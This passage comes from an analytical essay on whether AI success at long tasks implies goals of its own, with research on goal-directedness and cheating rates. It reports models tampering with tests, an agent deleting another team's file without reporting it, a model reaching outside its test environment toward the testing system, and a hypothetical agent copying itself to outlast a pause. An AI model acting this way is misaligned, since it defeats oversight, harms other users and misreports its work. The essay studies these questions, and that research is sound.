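2. A system that completes such tasks reliably has to return to the same target after each obstacle. This is close to a matter of logic, because a system that wandered off to a new target each time would seldom reach the original one.
3. A system that reaches a target from many starting points, despite many obstacles, wants it "in the behaviorist sense". This is a definition.
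4. So a system that reliably completes long tasks wants something in that sense. This follows from the first three steps.
5. What it wants will probably differ from what its developers trained it to pursue and from what its users ask for. This is a separate empirical claim.
6. Once it is capable enough, it will treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. This is a prediction that depends on the fifth step.

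Soares makes no claim about feelings. He borrows an example from Yudkowsky, who said that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might reasonably start talking about its goals.

Persistence matters more as tasks get longer. If a task has 50 serious obstacles and a system has a 0.9 probability of getting back on course after each, it will finish about once in 200 attempts. With a probability of 0.99, it will finish about 60% of the time. A system can't avoid the need to get back on course by planning everything in advance. A research project with 20 experiments, each with two possible results, could unfold in more than a million ways, and a complete plan would have to cover them all. A researcher who reacts to results as they arrive has to interpret only 20 results.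 This is why Soares has described a reasoner as a way of compressing a plan.

The first four steps are hard to dispute, and Soares himself calls the point almost tautological. Recovering from setbacks is part of what agentic skill means, so a system with a lot of that skill wants something in the behaviourist sense. But a system could satisfy that definition without having any aim of its own that it carried from one situation to the next. It could return all day to a target that a user typed in that morning, then switch to another in the evening. The worrying conclusions come from the last two steps, and Soares says he offers even less argument for the fifth than for the others.

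Soares's definition of "wanting" is also broad. In *Intentions*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, describes a program called Builder that stacks blocks into towers and rebuilds them if somebody knocks them down. Minsky considers persistence one ingredient of having a goal, but not enough, because Builder just keeps finding blocks and putting them on other blocks, without any sense of an end result. Soares could reply that he cares about what a system does, not how it does it. That is sensible for someone worried about dangerous behaviour, but it means that "wanting" implies less about a system than it would about a person.

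### The argument in 2025

MIRI's *The Problem* restated the argument in 2025 and described solving long-term problems as "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Its example is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win but changes its tactics as soon as an opponent blocks its plan. According to MIRI, long tasks require both general skill at getting past obstacles and a disposition to keep going. But one can exist without the other. A consultant might solve every problem people bring her but never look for the next one, so somebody else would have to supply the persistence.

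Stockfish is a weaker example than it looks. One participant in the discussion of Soares's post pointed out that a chess program won't stop someone from flipping the board, because it has no representation of the game as something happening in the real world. Soares treats the gap between chess and longer tasks as a matter of degree, but making Stockfish better at chess wouldn't make it protect the board.

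*The Road to Wanting*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents wanting as something that comes in degrees. A thermostat can keep a house between 70°F and 74°F, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heating forever. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre watched a digger wasp drag a cricket to her burrow and leave it outside while she inspected the burrow. He moved the cricket a few inches while she was inside, and she dragged it back and inspected the burrow again. He repeated this forty times with the same result. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. A beaver can probably adapt further, fetching a different kind of twig when the first ones break. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that evolution favored each small gain in flexibility because it helped animals overcome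 a wider range of obstacles.

They use human evolution to support the claim that a trained system will want the wrong things. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in their surroundings these desires led to many descendants. When circumstances changed, people kept the desires and invented birth control. Selection for one thing did produce creatures that want another. However, wasps and humans could not receive new instructions from evolution each day, so their aims had to be innate. Developers can give a system a new instruction for every task. The animal examples therefore show that built-in wants are one good way to get persistence, but they are weaker evidence about systems that take instructions.

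Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure how hard a task must be before it requires persistence. In *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, also on the book's website, they allow that Alzheimer's disease might be curable with a simple drug that an AI with good medical intuitions could find. They think a cure for cancer is more likely to need a persistent, strategic system, and a cure for ageing more likely still. These doubts are reasonable, but they make the argument harder to test, because a system that cured Alzheimer's without any sign of wanting things wouldn't refute it.

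### Answering a question without wanting the result

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that Soares had overstated the link between succeeding at long tasks and wanting something. Christiano imagined a system that can tell people which action would produce the most of some outcome X, such as profit. Such a system need not want X. If it could answer the same question about Y equally well, its skill would lie in working out which actions lead to which results, and the aim would come from the question. Language models could already suggest ways past an obstacle when asked, so Christiano thought it was wrong to call success at long tasks without wanting anything a contradiction, or even an extreme surprise.

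He also thought the argument switched between two meanings of "want". In the first, a system wants whatever its latest prompt tells it to achieve, so its users can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments that AI is dangerous usually concern a second kind of wanting, which people can't control or test for. Showing that long tasks require the first kind doesn't show that they require the second.

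Christiano does expect more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in a wide variety of situations during training may come to want reward itself, or something that usually goes with it. On this view, general competence and broad training matter more than task length.

Another commenter pointed out that people can make plans for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. A defender of Soares replied that this changed the subject. Soares accepts that a system can pursue X without wanting X, but asks whether it can do long tasks without wanting anything at all. Somebody who makes such a plan to answer a question presumably has a reason for answering it. A system that answers hard and varied questions very well might likewise have goals, and answering questions might not be the main one. This reply relies heavily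 on the comparison with people, who always have other things they want. It also depends on what happens inside the system, which the behaviourist definition was meant to set aside.

Another participant observed that people drop many of their wants without trying to preserve them. A business may start making apple pies because they are profitable and stop when they aren't. Someone objected that the owners probably want money, and that this desire lasts. Both points seem right, and they apply to AI as well. An AI told to finish a report by Friday could hold that goal as loosely as the business holds its goal of making pies. That leaves open whether the AI also has a lasting desire behind the goal, like the desire for money.

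Steven Byrnes, who later reviewed Soares's post, accepted the link between long tasks and wanting but thought it too obvious to prove much. He pointed out that the same fact may disappoint an investor, who sees that AI can't yet found and run a company, and relieve someone worried about AI, who sees that it doesn't pursue long-term goals by itself. He also listed ways to avoid disaster that the post doesn't discuss. For instance, a system might want to finish a task but want even more to act with integrity, as many people do. Or people could keep a human involved at each stage and never build systems that pursue long-term goals alone.

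### A model in a loop

Suppose the owner of a dental clinic asks for a website where patients can book appointments. A short computer program stores her request and 40 tests that the site has to pass. The program sends a language model the request, the code so far and the latest error message, and prompts it for the next step. The program then carries out that step and runs the tests, repeating this cycle until the site passes all 40. On the third day, the company that supplies the calendar software withdraws it. The program sends the error message to the model, the model returns a step that uses a different calendar, and the work continues.

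Together, the program and the model returned to their target after an unforeseen obstacle, so by Soares's definition the pair wants a working booking site. Neither would have managed this alone, because the program can't solve problems and the model stops after each answer. The table shows what each level steers towards, and what would happen if somebody replaced the stored request and tests with ones for a staff rota.

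| Level | What it steers towards | Source of the aim | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic owner | More bookings | Her business | Still wants more bookings |
| Program and model together | A site that passes the tests | The stored request | Build the rota |
| Program alone | Nothing beyond repeating its cycle | Its programmer | Repeats the same cycle |
| Model, each time the program consults it | A useful next step, if training worked as intended | Training | Suggests a step towards the rota |

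*The Road to Wanting* gives a similar warning about confusing levels. The engineers who built Deep Blue wanted fame and promotion, while Deep Blue searched for good chess moves, so it would be wrong to say that Deep Blue wanted its engineers to be famous. By the same reasoning, the fact that the whole arrangement reliably produces a booking site doesn't show that the model wants one.

The model might still have an aim of its own. If its developers rewarded it in training whenever a program passed its tests, it might have learned to get tests passed by any available means, including rewriting them. It would then tamper with the tests for the rota as it had with those for the booking site. Because this aim would stay the same when the request changed, it would belong to the model rather than the request. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another essay on the book's website, mentions that Claude 3.7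 Sonnet sometimes altered tests instead of solving the problem.

Treating the model and the program together as an agent answers Christiano only in part. It shows that a system can pursue a long-term goal even if its model wants nothing, and such a system could do harm. If the request says that the site must be ready by Friday, the model might suggest running a copy of the program on a second computer, simply because that is a good answer to a question about avoiding delays. The copy could then keep running after a technician pauses the original on Thursday. But the clinic owner can read and change the request, and somebody can inspect the program, which is ordinary code. A goal stored this way is much easier to find and correct than one hidden in a neural network. One participant compared the arrangement to a short-sighted employee whose manager keeps assigning the next job.

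How long this separation lasts depends on how developers train the model. They could have people judge its work an hour at a time, which would mean roughly 1,000 judgements for six months of full-time work. The model would then learn to produce hours of work that look good to a reviewer, but this would do little to make it aim for a good result in the sixth month. If developers instead rewarded the model only when the whole project succeeded, training would tend to favour models that aim at the final result.

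Training on hourly judgements can make a system less successful. Suppose a reviewer prefers a familiar step that leads to success in 50% of projects over a strange one that leads to success in 80%. Training on the reviewer's judgements teaches the system the familiar step, so the developer gives up 30 percentage points of success in exchange for work that a person can follow. Training on final results teaches the strange step, but it is slower because the developer has to wait for each project to end. The dispute about wanting therefore depends partly on which kind of training produces the best systems for long tasks, and a definition of wanting can't settle that.

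### Why people may build agents anyway

People might turn capable systems into agents even if they don't have to. Gwern, who writes about AI and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that competition will push them to do so. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work as a tool. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool works out which action would best achieve some result and displays the answer, while an agent also carries out that action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores possible routes and shows the best one, leaving the driver to decide.

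Gwern replies that people want to be at their destination without driving, rather than to get good directions. Human approval also slows the work. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for the computer's work and five for a person to approve its steps. Making the computer 100 times faster cuts the job to five hours and three minutes. Removing the approvals as well cuts it to three minutes. The person may eventually make the results worse, too. Gwern reports that in a form of chess where people play with computer help, players from around 2007 increasingly lost through human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit.

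Systems that act may also learn more efficiently, because they can choose what to find out next. For example, an electrician looking for a single break in a cable of 1,024 sections can test whether the signal reaches a given joint. If she chooses each joint based on the last result, she needs ten tests. If she has to choose all the joints beforehand, she must test all 1,023 to be sure of finding the break. She could follow a tool's advice on which joint to test next and still need only ten tests, but she would then be the slow part of the process.

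Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it as good as a tool, and it can also act whenever acting helps. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when to act. It also compares only the best possible systems, so a developer with a limited budget might still find a good tool easier to train than a good agent.

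Gwern's argument is about incentives, and it doesn't show that capable systems have to want anything, despite the word "want" in its title. Like the clinic's program and model, an agent in Karnofsky's sense carries out the best action for achieving a result, which someone else may have chosen. Gwern gives strong reasons to expect more systems with agentic skill and the power to act. Whether they also acquire aims of their own depends on whether Soares or Christiano is right. The incentives can also change, and Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents.

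Stuart Armstrong's *Tools want to become agents* describes how a tool's advice could lead to the tool being put in charge. Suppose somebody asks a very capable tool for the best plan that uses only the resources they control. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be more capable than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to put it in charge. The tool could recommend this without wanting power, though its owner would still have to agree.

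### The argument from coherence

A more abstract argument is meant to derive goals from the mathematics of rational choice. Suppose a system prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny to exchange any drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it will pay for juice, then for coffee, then for tea again, spending three pence to end up with the drink it started with.

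Coherence theorems connect preferences that avoid such problems with the maximisation of a single quantity, called utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known one in the 1940s. It concerns choices between gambles, and its conditions include that preferences never go round in a circle. If a chooser's preferences meet the conditions, we can give every outcome x a number u(x) so that the chooser always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

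expected utility = Σ p(x) × u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x.

For example, if tea has a utility of 1, coffee 0.6 and juice 0, the chooser prefers a guaranteed cup of coffee to a coin toss between tea and juice, because the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5. Yudkowsky and others have argued that a highly capable system will have few preferences that waste its resources, so it will behave as if it maximises expected utility. Such a system would seem to be an agent with goals.

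Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in 2018 that any behaviour maximises some utility function. We can choose a function that gives 1 to every history in which the system does what it actually does, and 0 to every other history. The system that kept paying for drinks maximises this function perfectly, and so does a robot that only twitches. Karnofsky had already made the same point about Google Maps, in a passage that Gwern quotes. If every possible system maximises some utility function, we can't infer that a capable system has goals from the fact that it maximises one.

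If utility depends only on which drink the system ends up with and how much money it has left, the theorem does rule out preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because no three utilities can be ordered that way. But this assumes that the system cares only about final results, which is most of what the argument was meant to prove. Soares's definition of wanting avoids this problem because it requires a system to get past obstacles. The twitching robot doesn't meet that definition, since it wouldn't untie itself if someone tied it up.

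Von Neumann and Morgenstern also assume that the chooser can compare any two options. A system might instead leave some pairs unranked, as we have to do with systems A and C unless we choose weights for the tasks. Such a system does not place all outcomes on a single scale, but it can still avoid losing money through a series of exchanges if it never accepts an option that it ranks below one it has already given up.

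A more modest argument is that users mostly care about results, so training that rewards results will tend to remove behaviour that wastes time or money. This makes it plausible that capable systems will pursue results efficiently when asked, but leaves open whether they will pursue any results without being asked.

### What each side predicted

Both sides expected AI systems to complete longer tasks but disagreed about what would come with that success. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (Gillen and Barnett, 2024) was close to Soares's position. It predicted that AIs able to do novel science equivalent to years of human work would pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

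| Source | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Soares | Systems that succeed at longer tasks will steer more persistently towards particular outcomes, probably not the ones their developers intended |
| MIRI | Systems will look more goal-oriented as they get better at long-term objectives, as OpenAI's o1 model already did |
| Gillen and Barnett | Systems able to do novel science will show misaligned, goal-directed behaviour |
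| Christiano | Systems can complete longer tasks without wanting things, but wanting becomes more likely as general competence grows |
| Gwern | Users will prefer systems that act to systems that only advise, unless the agents are considerably worse |

Christiano asked Soares to name a task that AI couldn't do before it wanted things. A defender cited Soares's older suggestion to train a model only on text written before 1990 and see whether it could invent later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. Success would be impressive, but the task tests original thinking more directly than it tests wanting.

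Another participant gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that judges would prefer at least half the time to a random novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, the participant was 85% confident that systems basically as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others objected that nobody had said how to measure "tool-like", and one thought that doing so would take substantial scientific progress.

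Soares and Christiano both expect a system that succeeds at long tasks to keep working on its assignment when something goes wrong, so success alone doesn't show which of them is right. A better test would be to change or cancel the assignment partway through and see whether the system keeps pursuing the old target, or some other target that appears across unrelated tasks. If Soares is right, this behaviour should become more common as systems succeed at longer tasks, whereas Christiano's view implies that it should depend more on how broadly developers have trained a system with rewards, even among systems equally good at long tasks.

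## What do measurements of AI models show about ability and agency?

Researchers would need to measure agentic skill (success at long tasks) and agentic disposition (a lasting tendency to pursue particular outcomes) separately in the same models to settle whether the skill brings the disposition. Skill is much easier to measure, because a tester only has to set a task and see whether the model finishes it. Disposition shows in what a model does without instructions, or when it could get a good score by breaking the rules, and researchers have far less practice measuring that.

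### Is agentic skill separate from general capability?

If agentic skill were a separate ability, scores on the benchmarks that test it should rise and fall together even after accounting for scores on other benchmarks. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) looked for this pattern in data from 6 July 2026 on a public leaderboard run by the firm Artificial Analysis. The main analysis covers the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one reasoning-effort setting, so the same model can appear more than once.

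Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid or agentic work, and Zhu calls them the economic benchmarks. They are GDPval (professional assignments), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (command-line tasks) and two versions of τ-Bench (tool use over many steps). The other eight cover areas such as academic knowledge, scientific programming and following instructions.

Zhu fixed the hypotheses and the thresholds for judging them before the analysis. The first hypothesis was that one factor would dominate, and it did. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the total variance. With twelve benchmarks, that corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.78, so the strong general factor in AI models is not just a result of using few benchmarks. When Zhu extracted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variance that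 the benchmarks share).

The second hypothesis concerned release dates, which accounted for about half of the variance in models' scores on the first factor. After Zhu removed each benchmark's trend over time, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set, so Zhu reported the test as failed.

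The uncertainty around this result matters more than the narrow miss. The 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7, so these data can't establish that the share fell at all. When Zhu kept only one entry for each of the 89 underlying models, the share fell by 24.1 points, which would have passed.

The third hypothesis was that the economic benchmarks would form their own factor once the trend over time was removed. It also failed, because parallel analysis kept only one factor. Zhu extracted three anyway, as an exploration, and all four economic benchmarks then loaded mainly on the same factor. Their loadings on it ranged from 0.50 to 1.01, while those of the other eight benchmarks averaged 0.32. But the factors were closely related, with two of the three pairs correlating at about 0.7, and no rule for choosing the number of factors supported three. The grouping is worth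 testing on new data, especially since "Claudiness" and the agentic axis of the four-ability model suggest a similar one.

In the fourth test, Zhu checked whether knowing more about a model than its average score helps predict its other scores. Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. On the four economic benchmarks, an average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The gain was small, but its 95% interval excludes zero. It was clear for three of the four and uncertain for the other, τ²-Bench.

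The economic benchmarks formed no factor of their own, yet several factors predicted them better than one index did. Both results can be right, because a difference between groups of benchmarks can be large enough to improve predictions but too small to count as a separate factor under the usual rules. Kaiser's rule, for example, kept only one factor for three mathematics and three coding benchmarks that correlated at 0.8 within a subject and 0.55 between subjects. Yet when one of those coding benchmarks is predicted from the other five, their plain average explains 59% of its variance, while separate averages for mathematics and coding explain 72%, because the two remaining coding benchmarks can then be given more weight.

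Parallel analysis was stricter still, requiring the second eigenvalue to exceed 1.57. In Zhu's data it was 0.91. With twelve benchmarks, a second ability would have had to explain more than about 13% of the total variance in the scores to count.

The better predictions aren't evidence of a special agentic ability, though, because using three factors helped slightly more, on average, with the eight other benchmarks than with the four economic ones. When predicting each economic benchmark, Zhu kept the other three among the predictors, and hiding all four at once would have been a harder test. The advantage of using three factors appeared with linear methods, which fitted best, but reversed with methods built on decision trees.

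Zhu's results support the view that models' scores contain more structure than one number captures, and that agentic skill has so far mostly risen along with other abilities. They can't show that these must rise together, because developers have been training models for knowledge and agentic work at the same time, and a leaderboard records only the combined result.

### Short tests that predict success at long tasks

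Researchers can also break agentic skill into parts. In *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (NeurIPS 2025), Brown, Du Toit and colleagues suggested that success at long tasks depends on simpler abilities such as persistence, dexterity and adaptability. They designed simple tests of these abilities, which a computer can generate in any quantity, and compared the results with scores on the software benchmark SWE-bench.

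A test of adaptability, based on developmental psychology, correlated with SWE-bench at 0.95. Three other tests correlated with it at more than 0.8. One test that takes about ten steps correlated strongly with many that take hundreds, which could save evaluators much time and money. Adaptability plausibly matters a great deal, since the digger wasp that inspected her burrow forty times was very persistent but barely adaptable.

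But a correlation of 0.95 doesn't show that adaptability makes agents succeed. Nearly all benchmarks correlate when some models are much more capable than others, and the highest of several correlations is likely to be partly luck. Brown and colleagues predicted SWE-bench scores correctly, but with large margins of error. A more direct test of their idea would be to train a copy of a model to be more adaptable and see whether it did better at long tasks.

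A model that persists on these tests is working on a task that a tester gave it, so we can't tell from its score whether it would persist at anything else.

### Do models use the ability they have?

A pupil who gets a low mark may be unable to do the work or may not have tried. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these explanations in AI models. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

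goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its capabilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the model did as well as it could, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to choose two blocks from a set and stack them into the tallest possible tower. Each block is between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks, choosing two at random gives an average tower of 15 centimetres, and choosing the tallest two gives 17.5. Suppose a model can measure well enough to average 17.4 but actually averages 16.8. It gains 1.8 centimetres over random choice out of the 2.4 it could gain, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A less capable model that could average only 16.6, and did, would score 1 despite building shorter towers.

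To measure a model's capability, Everitt and colleagues first gave it each part of the task separately, such as estimating the height of one block. They then simulated the towers it would build if it did each part as well within the full task as it had separately. Their other tasks included dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one version, each action had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and Wikipedia passages occasionally appeared as distractions.

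The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, which is taller than any block could be.

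Goal-directedness didn't closely follow capability. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than the other models when they also had to plan it. The order of the models stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests the measure reflects something stable about each model. The order also mostly matched the results of a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse.

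With only eight models, however, these results are compatible with quite a strong link between capability and goal-directedness. Even a correlation of exactly zero in a sample that small would have a 95% interval from about -0.7 to 0.7. Combining several steps may also be a separate skill, so a model could do every step well, fail to put them together, and look unmotivated. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always understood how the steps fitted together, which makes this explanation less likely.

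A follow-up by other researchers, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also warns that repeated failure may reflect limited capability. It adds probes, which are simple programs that try to read information from a network's internal activity. If an agent walks to the wrong corner of a maze and a probe shows that its internal map puts the goal there, the agent is pursuing the goal but is mistaken about where it is.

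Neither method measures agentic disposition directly, because the tester chooses the goals in both. Similarly, an employee can work hard at whatever the manager asks for and have no plans of their own for the company. A low score might be more revealing. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that takes too few measurements may be pursuing that background goal at the expense of the one in its instructions.

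### Consistent mistakes and random ones

A model that was pursuing some outcome of its own should make mistakes that lean in one direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is consistent in this way and how much is random. They started from a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right answer. Variance measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 104 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that answers 96 half the time and 104 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", so the first model has an error-incoherence of 0 and the second has 1.

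The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models each question at least 30 times. The tasks included GPQA, SWE-bench and questions about safety. Claude Sonnet 4 answered a safety question about being disconnected differently almost every time.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became. Harder questions take longer, but that explains only part of the increase. When Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, the longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

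The effect of size was less consistent. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, coherence stayed level or fell as models grew, though that trend was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. If bias² falls from 8 to 2 while variance falls from 8 to 4, the total error falls from 16 to 6, but error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67%. Something similar happened when researchers trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably.

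Combining several attempts can remove much of the randomness. If a model's single answers have a variance of 4, the average of four independent answers has a variance of 1. This works well for exam questions, but it can't correct an action that an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results are reasonable evidence about how models fail at difficult tasks, and they count against the idea that capability alone makes behaviour more coherent. They are much weaker evidence about what goals, if any, a model is disposed to pursue. A model can always give the same wrong boiling point for a chemical without having a goal, and a model with a goal of its own might answer every chemistry question correctly.

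The tasks also had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the scoring matched what people wanted. They worry that where training rewards the wrong thing, both variance and the other sources of bias could shrink as models improve, so that most of the remaining error would come from consistently pursuing the wrong target. Their findings are also compatible with part of Soares's argument. If uncorrected errors build up over a long task, then systems that finish long tasks must be good at correcting them.

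### Measuring tendencies apart from capabilities

In the usual formulas for test scores, more capability always helps, but a propensity, or tendency to behave in a particular way, can be too strong or too weak. An assistant may delete the wrong files if it isn't cautious enough, or ask for permission before every step if it is too cautious. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) therefore gives each task an "ideal band" and predicts that a model will probably succeed if its propensity lies within that band.

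The researchers shifted the propensities of six families of language models in both directions and measured the effects. Their estimates from one benchmark predicted how the models would behave on tasks outside it. Propensities and capabilities together also predicted results better than either alone, so a capability score leaves out propensities that affect even ordinary performance.

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends the approach to more propensities, which a team that included psychologists chose from earlier work on testing AI. To place a model on a scale, a tester can vary its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation) in steps from −3 to +3, then score its responses against the ideal bands.

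If an instruction can make the same model bolder or more cautious, that tendency can change without retraining. This is better evidence that the tendency is independent of ability than a comparison between different companies' models, which differ in both ability and training. But a tendency produced by an instruction isn't the model's own disposition. To find the model's own dispositions, testers would have to look for behaviour that stays the same when the instructions change.

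Ideal bands also make it hard to rank models by their propensities. More caution is better for a model below the band and worse for one above it, and the band differs between tasks.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

Researchers have measured the tendency of many recent models to cheat. An AI agent cheats, or "hacks the reward", when it gets credit for a task by taking a shortcut it shouldn't, such as tampering with the program that scores it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models did this, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

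Cheating rates run from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. To see whether behaviour follows capability, we can compare these rates with the Intelligence Index, a general score that combines nine benchmarks. The index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In November, Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first and GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second with a score of 62, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

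| Model | Intelligence Index | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Highest | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | 8.0% to 19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |

Among these models, cheating seems to depend more on the developer than on capability. OpenAI's two models are five points apart on the index but only 0.3 percentage points apart in cheating rate, and Anthropic's two cheat at the same rate. Gemini 4 Carbon falls between Astra and Opus 5.5 in capability, but Google's Gemini 4 models cheat about twice as often or more than twice as often as Anthropic's two. The smaller differences may be chance. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5.

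Over a wider range of capability, weaker models seem to cheat more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, scored no higher than 46 on the index in October. The four open-weight models in Gray Swan's tests cheated at rates from 16.6% to 44.1%. But the seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which also make most of the highest-scoring models. The pattern may arise because these companies spend more on both capability and good behaviour.

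The same training can change both a model's skill and its disposition, which makes such comparisons hard to interpret. If developers reward a model for passing software tests, it may become a better programmer, learn to tamper with the tests, or both. They may then train it to stop tampering. Faisal also mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. A released model's cheating rate reflects all of this training, so no correlation across released models can show how capability alone affects cheating.

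The capability score, too, measures more than capability. Artificial Analysis gives 5% of the index to not making up answers, which depends partly on whether a model tends to decline questions it can't answer. A model that guesses instead therefore loses a few points, even if it can answer just as many questions correctly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found no clear link between capability and cheating in a different set of tests. Models had to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters, while obeying rules about what they could attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to cheat some of the time. AISI infers that training techniques strongly affect cheating. An AI monitor identified the attempts and may have missed some. If more capable models conceal their cheating better, the missed attempts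 could hide a rising trend.

In one case, AISI accidentally set a test that was impossible to solve. The model kept looking for workarounds, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing system. The model wanted the hidden string in Soares's behaviourist sense. But AISI had given it that target, so even this persistence doesn't show that it had a goal of its own.

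Cheating is only one disposition, and by itself it doesn't measure agency. A model that rewrites its tests may only be taking the quickest route to what its user asked for. Another model might have strong aims of its own and never cheat, because it cares about honest work or wants people to trust it. Models also rank differently on other behaviours. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's, but Faisal reports that Google's were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

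An experiment can change a model's situation without changing its training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Vaid varied the record of teammates' work that the agents could see. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

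Agents that see a cheat may copy it partly because they learn how to do it, which would add to their capability as well as change their behaviour. But how the cheat was labelled also mattered. When Vaid changed only the label, nearly every agent copied a cheat marked as accepted, while fewer, though still most, copied one marked as rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

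The same models behaved differently depending on what Vaid showed them, so training can't explain these differences. They are strong evidence that a model's cheating can change a great deal while its underlying ability stays the same. They also make a cheating rate look less like a fixed trait. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, so a model that rarely cheats in Gray Swan's scenarios may cheat much more often alongside agents that cheat.

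## Which arguments about AI need a single scale?

Doubts about a single scale of intelligence matter only to arguments that rely on one. Some predictions about machines becoming "more intelligent" require only that machines can be ranked on one ability, and others require only a machine that beats people at everything on some list. Claims about the speed of progress require the most, because they depend on a scale on which the sizes of gains can be compared.

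### The intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would surpass every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Most of this argument only requires ranking machines by their ability to design machines. Each machine has to be better at this than its designer. A machine that surpassed engineers at design alone could start the process. But a machine that improves on human designs may still be unable to design a better machine than itself, and a single scale of intelligence wouldn't show that it can.

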